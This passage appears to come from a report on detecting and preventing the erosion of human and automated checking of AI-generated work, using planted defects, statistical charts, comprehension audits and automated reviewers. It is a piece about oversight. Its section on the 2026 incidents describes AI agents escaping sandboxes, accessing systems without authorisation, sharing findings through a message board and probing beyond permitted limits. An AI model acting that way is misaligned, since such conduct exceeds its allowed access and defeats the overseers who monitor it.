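This assumes the original 80% is known. If the team also has to estimate that rate from planted defects, it needs about 320 in each batch. Even with the original rate known, detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 75%, takes about 590 planted defects, nearly four times as many as detecting a fall to 70%.

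A cumulative-sum chart uses each result as it arrives, so the team doesn't have to wait for all 155. The team keeps a score that starts at zero and never goes below it. If the chart is tuned to detect a rise in misses from 20% to 30%, each miss adds ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.405 and each catch subtracts ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.134. While reviewers miss 20%, ten planted defects lower the score by about 0.26 on average, so it stays near zero. Once they miss 30%, the score rises by about 0.28 on average for every ten. The team investigates when the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise.

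| Threshold | Planted defects until the alarm, if misses have risen to 30% | Planted defects between false alarms, if misses stay at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 40 | about 170 |
| 3 | about 73 | about 625 |
| 4 | about 107 | about 1,930 |

These are averages from standard approximations. Exact figures would be somewhat higher in both columns, because the score usually ends up a little above the threshold when it crosses it. With a threshold of 3, a team that plants ten defects a week would notice the change after about seven weeks and have a false alarm about every 14 months. The 155-defect test would take the same team more than 15 weeks.

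Both methods assume a sudden fall, whereas drift is slow. If the catch rate settles at 75%, the chart above takes about 165 planted defects to signal. The choice of baseline matters even more, because a baseline that moves each quarter builds marginal creep into the measurement. Suppose the rate falls by 2 points a quarter, from 80% to 70% over five quarters. A team that compares each quarter only with the one before would need about 3,500 planted defects a quarter to notice the first fall, even if it knew the previous rate exactly. If it compares with the original 80%, 155 are enough by the end of the fifth quarter.

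In the earlier worked example on the 2025 review data, reviewers found 39% of the faults if their attention had slipped, or still 50% if the code had improved. Distinguishing these two cases takes about 175 planted defects. The median reviewer in those data had done only 17 reviews, so a test like this can assess a team but not one person.

Comprehension audits are proposed tests of whether developers understand the work they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that if a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. One failure shows that some staff do not understand their work, but not that understanding has declined, which is harder to establish.

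The main weakness of any such test is that people plant errors they can think of, and reviewers may be worst at finding the kinds nobody thought of. Suppose half of the real defects are simple mistakes like the planted ones, and reviewers catch 80% of them throughout. The other half are subtle design errors, and the catch rate for those falls from 60% to 30%. The catch rate for all real defects then falls from 70% to 55%, while the chart of planted errors caught stays flat.

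The same difficulty affects tests of how well a company oversees its AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes telling an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses or manipulate results in a controlled environment, then measuring the share of attempts that the company's safeguards catch. It warns that a controlled environment is less realistic, that an AI told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted, and that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure the oversight achieved in real work.

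Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, especially if one person or program writes them all. A team can check for this by comparing the catch rate on familiar patterns with the rate on new ones. Errors that got past review and were found later make good models for new planted errors, because they are known to be hard to catch.

Testing reviewers also changes their behaviour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites experiments by Mosier and colleagues from 1996, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation. If any change might contain a planted defect, reviewers may read everything more carefully. That is useful, but the test then no longer measures ordinary practice. Planting defects also makes them more common, and people who find errors more often may look harder for them. For the invented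 team with 50 defects a month, ten planted defects a week would nearly double the number reviewers meet.

### Near misses and errors found later

A near miss is an error that got past at least one safeguard before another safeguard, or luck, stopped it. The number of reported near misses can rise because checks have weakened, because there is more work, or because staff report more freely. It can fall because work is safer or because people have stopped reporting, as the Finnish data on incidents and deaths suggest. Automatic alerts depend less on people's willingness to report, but someone still has to decide what each alert means, so it is worth recording how many alerts staff dismiss and how many of those turn out to be real.

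Errors found after a check are more direct evidence that the check missed something. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes recording the share of AI-generated outputs with defects, broken down by how much oversight each output received. But people tend to check risky work more closely, so closely checked outputs could contain more defects even if checking works well. Comparing outputs within one type of work is fairer, and assigning the level of checking at random is fairest.

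Detection latency, the time between when someone makes an error and when it is found, lengthens when errors pass more checks unseen. Suppose review finds errors after one day, later tests find them after a week, and customers find the rest after 90 days. If review catches 80% of errors and the tests catch half of the remainder, the average latency is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 90 = 10.5 days. If review catches only 60%, the average is 20 days, although people have made no more errors than before. Searching old code also raises the average by turning up old errors. Recent work tends to look better than it is because its slowest errors have not surfaced yet, so a team should compare periods by the share of known errors found within, say, 30 days. In an extreme case at Anthropic, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real computer system during a test in April 2026. According to a letter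 to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, this went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This is a single case, so it cannot show that delays were growing.

### Why outcome figures can stay flat

Outcome figures include only the failures that somebody notices, and people notice fewer failures when they check less. If the volume of work also grows, the recorded failure rate can stay the same while many more errors get through.

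Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them with a defect. Reviewers catch 80% of the defects, so 10 get through. The team notices half of these within the month and reverts 5 changes, a revert rate of 0.5%. Later the team merges 3,000 changes a month, 150 of them with a defect, and reviewers catch 70%, so 45 get through. Fewer people now know the code, so the team notices only a third of these and reverts 15 changes. The revert rate is still 0.5%, but the number of unnoticed defects has risen from 5 to 30 a month.

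He and colleagues make a similar point about the company with the doubling target, warning that a rise in pull requests can lower the share that are reverts even when reverts increase. They estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before adoption and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share fell by about a fifth. The lower share could still mean that the code got better.

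Even when a team counts incidents accurately, they can be too rare to reveal drift quickly. In the earlier invented example, noticed incidents rose from 0.06 to 0.18 a month after both reviewers slackened. To detect that rise with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% chance of detection as before, the team would have to count incidents for about 67 months. It would expect 4 incidents in that time at the old rate and 12 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 8. Detecting the first reviewer's fall in catch rate from 60% to 40% would take about 51 planted defects, or five weeks at ten a week.

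### What the 2026 incident reports document

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used Artifactory as a message board to share their findings. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report lists earlier signs of trouble.

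| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response described |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to agents scanning the internal network and using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
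| 5 July | After Artifactory became unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and on 20 July linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

On 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response.

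However, OpenAI's report does not document any relaxation of checking before the decision of 27 June. Showing that the decision was drift would require evidence that staff had once stopped evaluations for similar alerts. The evaluation deliberately ran without the protections OpenAI uses in its products, so that it could measure what the models were capable of. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding and had never covered research work like this, so its absence was not drift. The company says that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

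Parts of the sequence resemble Vaughan's account of NASA. Leaders responsible for incident response did not realise what the message board meant, although people lower down had seen it, which is close to structural secrecy. In early July, staff also found a problem, repaired the cause they knew about and resumed. But that happened once, whereas at NASA the accepted level of damage grew over many flights. Responders also treated the compromise as a security incident, not as something acceptable.

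When OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning after the incident, it found that agents had probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the main model. Training had rewarded some of this probing. This was a change in the agents' behaviour, not in human checking, but a regular count of such probing might have shown the rise earlier.

The independent investigation cannot fill the gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) says that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on that week. That week began the day the tests resumed, after the decisions of May, June and early July that would matter most for judging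 whether standards had drifted. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind.

Anthropic's account comes closer to documenting a slide in checking. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents because an outside evaluator's test environment mistakenly had internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It does not say that these gaps in coverage had once been smaller.

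The evidence about checking comes from a different part of the company's work, the environments in which it trains its models. These are sets of tasks with automatic rewards, and a badly built one can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic had developed an automated review of all its environments, and a person decided on each one the review flagged. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and faulty ones faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as having problems, and readmitted those only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

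This fits a shortage of reviewers better than it fits habituation, and Anthropic responded by halting changes rather than accepting the lower standard. The company hypothesizes that imperfections in its quality control contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, behaving worse than the production models. This makes it plausible that flawed environments matter, but it does not show that the ones reviewers wrongly dismissed caused anything. The immediate cause of the incidents disclosed in July was the evaluator's mistake with internet access.

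Anthropic's pre-release auditing also gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, according to its later assessment. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or looks for one elsewhere. The exercise is similar to a seeded defect, except that it tests the model instead of the reviewer.

Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. That suggests the criteria were too loose, but not that they had become looser over time. Telling whether reviewers had begun to dismiss more flags or had always dismissed some wrongly would require monthly counts of flags raised, flags dismissed and dismissals later overturned, and the company has published none.

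## Ways to keep checking standards from sliding

Anthropic froze changes to its training environments only after its reviewers had fallen behind. Most remedies are meant to work before that happens. Rasmussen compared three of them: widening the safety margin, campaigning for safer habits, and making the boundary of safe performance visible to the people who work near it. Later proposals are meant to limit how much output reaches the checkers, or to keep the checkers alert and competent.

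### Wider margins and campaigns

The simplest way to widen the margin is to add a safeguard, such as a second reviewer. But Rasmussen expected people to use up the extra margin, as researchers had found happened after roads got separate bicycle paths. Some psychologists explain this as risk homeostasis, meaning that people adjust their behaviour to keep their perceived risk steady. Rasmussen thought drivers respond instead to how the car handles as they get close to losing control.

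Code review gives people much less to respond to than driving does, because a reviewer who misses a defect gets no signal like the tyre slip a driver feels. Reviewers can see that a colleague or a program has also checked the change, so a check they cannot see, such as rereading a random sample of approved changes, should give them less to adapt to. This is an inference from Rasmussen's account, and no study cited here has tested it.

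Safety campaigns counter the pressures of cost and effort, but Rasmussen expected them to work only while they last. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, which combines 24 interviews at Microsoft with a survey of 2,590 developers there, describes some of the pressure that a campaign for careful review would face. In the survey, 41% of respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 42% felt it more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% felt it less often. One interviewee said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review", and others thought that performance reviews might reward numbers such as merged pull requests per week.

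A reminder to read carefully leaves those incentives in place. Surveyed developers rated support and resources for review among the most helpful strategies. Such support changes the pressure on reviewers, so its effects should last longer than those of a reminder campaign. But only about 9% of the invited developers replied, and their ratings are opinions. Nobody measured whether better-supported reviewers catch more errors.

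### Stating what people must check

Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to make the boundaries of safe performance visible. He also wanted people to be able to practise near them, and argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes under pressure.

He described how this works in nuclear power. Designers predict the risk of a major accident from assumptions such as how often each safeguard fails. Once the authorities accept the prediction, those assumptions become the specification for running the plant, and managers can compare actual operation with them.

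A team that checks AI-written code could also write down what its safety depends on. It might require human review of 85% of changes, limit how many lines anyone approves in an hour, and plant defects to test whether reviewers still catch 80% of serious errors (both percentages are invented). The team would also have to specify that steering the agent does not count as review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests in a public GitHub dataset got no review, and that people who did take part often only steered the agent.

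Some existing rules are very simple. *Level Up!* cites guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project that require human review of every pull request, and an instruction at StrongDM that people must not review code. Requiring review of everything is clear, but hard to sustain when output grows faster than the number of reviewers.

Meta has tried something in between. At Meta, lines of code per change roughly doubled in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%, while the share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's response, a system called RADAR that decides which changes may skip human review. It relies partly on a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. These are its main routes:

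| Source of the change | Conditions for skipping human review | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A script that makes a fixed kind of edit | People have approved the script | Not used |
| An AI agent working from a preset prompt | No incidents from this prompt in 60 days, few reverts and rejections, a daily cap, and acceptance by an AI reviewer | Lowest 20% of changes, or lowest 50% for prompts with a good record |
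| A human developer | Eligible author, no restricted code, acceptance by an AI reviewer, and a stricter second stage | Lowest 5% by default |

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. This comparison overstates RADAR's benefit, because RADAR picks changes that look safe. In an example from the paper, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, regardless of who reviewed them. A fairer test would randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or to a person.

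Meta also relaxed one threshold from the lowest-risk 25% of changes to the lowest 50%, and one organisation within the company effectively stopped applying the score to changes by bots. Writing the limit down did not stop it from moving, but it left a record, which gradual creep does not, so someone can question the change and reverse it. Adams and colleagues give only one pair of revert and incident ratios, with no figures for before and after the change, so we can't tell from their paper whether the relaxation made the code less safe.

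### Tying output to review capacity

Meta's daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes per prompt, and a prompt with a good record can get a higher cap. A good record may justify a smaller increase than it seems to. A prompt that merges 10 changes a day for 60 days without an incident has 600 clean changes. By the rule of three, that rules out only incident rates above 0.5%, and at that rate 2,000 changes a day would cause 10 incidents a day. The true rate is probably far lower, and an incident would disqualify the prompt, but raising the cap in small steps would allow more evidence to accumulate before each increase.

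Meta uses these caps to keep bots from flooding the system, and they do not depend on how much code people can read. A stricter rule would let AI output grow only as fast as measured review capacity. The figures from the company that He and colleagues studied give a rough idea of what that would cost. In April 2026 it opened 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people reviewed about 211 of them, 65 with a written comment. With the same number of reviews, it could have opened this many and kept its earlier standard (arithmetic from the study's rounded figures):

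| Standard kept from early 2025 | Pull requests | Cut from the actual 310 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89% get a human review | 237 | 24% |
| 39% get a human review with a written comment | 167 | 46% |

Even under the stricter standard, output would have been two thirds higher than in early 2025, partly because the company had 1.5 times as many reviewers. Nobody knows how valuable the lost pull requests were, and the calculation does not account for their increased length.

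People would adapt to this limit too. If the limit counts pull requests, developers can put more into each one, and 47% of the Microsoft respondents already encountered pull requests that were too large at least half the time. If the team measures capacity by the number of approvals, reviewers can raise it by reading less. The team would have to count only reviews by people whose catch rate it also tests.

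Anthropic's freeze and cURL's decision to stop paying for bug reports both reduced the inflow, but only after it had surged. No organisation described here permanently limits AI output to its measured review capacity. *Level Up!* recommends a less demanding step, requiring authors to work through an AI review before submitting. This moves work from the reviewer to the author without capping output, and respondents rated that kind of shift among the most helpful. Again, the evidence is self-reported and doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

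### Rotating reviewers and rechecking approvals

*Habituation at the Gate* proposes that teams take a second look at long runs of approvals, limit the share of agent-written pull requests any one person reviews, and show reviewers their own approval trend next to defects found later. The researchers tested none of these measures.

Rotating reviewers would help if their attention recovers during a break. If attention instead declines with the total number of reviews a person has done, sharing the work among five people only makes the decline five times slower. Rotation would probably help little with permission prompts, because even fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

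For code, rotation also has a drawback. Among the Microsoft respondents, 40% said that subtly incorrect code had become more common and 26% said it had become rarer, and interviewees said that seeing the harm in such changes takes knowledge of the product. A newcomer is fresh but may not have that knowledge, so it seems better to rotate among people who already know the same code.

Rechecking runs of approvals works only if the second reader does not rely on the first reviewer's decision and the results are compared with rechecks of reviewers who were not flagged. Suppose one approved change in 20 contains a missed defect and a second reader finds half of these. Rechecking 20 approvals will then turn up a defect about half the time, even if the first reviewer has not become less careful. A higher rate in the flagged runs than in the comparison group would be evidence of habituation.

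### Comprehension audits

Rotation relies on attentive reviewers being able to find faults, but people can lose that ability. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people stay competent to oversee work by doing it, and that AI now does that work for them. It recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots must fly without autopilot, and rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system. It reports no test of either recommendation, but its premise has some support. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding, code reading and debugging.

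In that paper, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose testing understanding directly at the companies that build the most advanced AI. External auditors would work inside the company for months, as follows:

1. **Selection.** The auditors follow the company's work and pick a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. They choose some contributions because they are important or because signs such as few review comments look worrying. They should pick a portion at random, so that the company can compare results over time.
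2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, experiments and decision records before the contributors know about the audit. They may decide not to go ahead and explain why in a screening report, but they must go ahead with contributions picked at random.
3. **Examination.** The contributors get short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them, and they must disclose anything they learned only afterwards.
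4. **Grading.** The auditors expect deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the findings. They do not expect an explanation of the model's internals beyond what the field knows. At least one contributor must be able to answer on every important aspect. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass for a gap in a noncritical part, or a failure for a significant gap in an important one.
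5. **Pause.** After a failure, the contributors stop developing the contribution and the company pauses any release or internal use that depends on it, until the auditors verify that the contributors have closed the gap. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything. If the meeting does not take place in time, the same hold applies until it does.
6. **Appeal.** The contributors or their managers can appeal to an audit review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't buy time to study, and the pause stays in force meanwhile.

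Nobody has run such an audit yet. The paper estimates that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and access. At that rate of about 45 auditor hours per audit, the 90 audits needed to detect a failure rate as low as 5% would occupy about eight full-time auditors for a quarter (arithmetic from the paper's figures). The audits would take little of the company's staff time, but the paper acknowledges that few organisations have the expertise to run them.

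Contributors could cram for the meeting or get their answers from an AI. According to the paper, short notice and unpredictable follow-up questions make cramming difficult, and contributors have less motive to cram because a failure must not harm anyone's career. These measures probably work against last-minute study. Auditors will find it harder to tell whether contributors understood the work when they approved it, since they meet them only later and have to infer this from records. A team might also give one member the job of explaining everything, but then at least someone would understand the work.

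The auditors' own standards may slide as well. The proposal predicts that auditors who depend on the company for income or access will come under pressure, and that companies will weaken the audits to keep up with competitors. It calls for rotating the auditors and having the review board watch for too many screening reports, overreliance on AI and diverging grades. Ultimately, it calls for governments to make the audits mandatory. The standard could still creep because auditors would periodically revise the grading criteria together with delegates from the company's research staff. The board could guard against this by asking new auditors to regrade old meetings without seeing the original grades, using the records that auditors would already keep in a tamper-proof system.

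The paper also acknowledges that a pilot that finds no gaps would be ambiguous, because either the staff understand their work or the audit cannot detect that they don't. Including a few people who answer questions about work they did not do would help distinguish the two, much as seeded defects help test reviewers.

### Automated review as a replacement

AI reviewers do not get tired, and in the tester experiment Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. The classifier also restored some checks that users had dropped. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for shell commands, nearly all broad enough to allow almost anything. That share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks. Auto mode, which uses the classifier, ignores these broad permissions while it is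 on, so the classifier checks commands that those users had stopped checking. These are Anthropic's own figures. In a test by the outside firm Apollo Research, the classifier still missed 7% of deliberately constructed attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it, down from 12%.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI code reviewers without relying on vendors' marketing. It uses 584 defects from bug reports in open-source projects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. The strongest AI reviewers found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The bugs were found only after the code was merged, so the original checks presumably missed them. Catching a third of what people miss would be a useful addition to human review, but the bugs are public and the models may have seen them in training.

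Whether the addition restores the margin depends on how people react to it. Suppose that a batch of code contains 100 defects and that people find 70 of them:

| AI reviewer | Defects missed if people still find 70 | Point at which the gain is gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | – |
| Finds 8.1% of what people miss | 28 | People find 67 |
| Finds a third of what people miss | 20 | People find 55 |

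With the weaker tool, a drop of about three points in human attention cancels the benefit. The stronger tool can offset a larger drop, but if people come to rely on it and find only 55 defects, the team catches no more than it did before. The benchmark provides little evidence about replacing people altogether, because a replacement would also have to find the 70 defects that people used to catch.

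The Microsoft survey suggests that reviewers will rely on AI to some extent. Of the respondents who had seen AI comments on pull requests, 89% checked whether the comments were valid, which catches false alarms but not problems the AI missed. 57% used the comments to understand the change or guide their attention, which makes the human check depend on the AI's, as when one nurse starts from another's answer. While 78% of respondents said AI had improved their reviews and 4% said it had worsened them, those who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to adopt it.

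It also matters whether anyone reads the AI's comments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In total, 163 reviews included a specific functional concern but still passed the change. At its high effort setting, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong changes, and 16 of those reviews identified the defect. A person reading those 16 reviews might have stopped the changes, but a system that acts only on the verdict would have merged them.

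A stricter AI reviewer can catch more defects but also reject more sound changes. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 65 defects in their own code. Their automated checks, which included an AI reviewer, stopped 64. Of the 47 defects that reached the reviewer, different models caught between 31 and 46, and they wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The researchers chose the model that caught the most defects, which also rejected the most sound changes. Most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses, but a person or another program still has to deal with each one, and people who mostly see false alarms may start to dismiss them. The researchers used the same planted defects to choose the model and to report the result, so 64 out of 65 is probably optimistic.

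These catch rates run from 8% to 98%, depending on the tool and the kind of defect, so a company can't learn its own rate from a published benchmark. It would have to plant defects in its own code, including the kinds its human reviewers used to catch, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.
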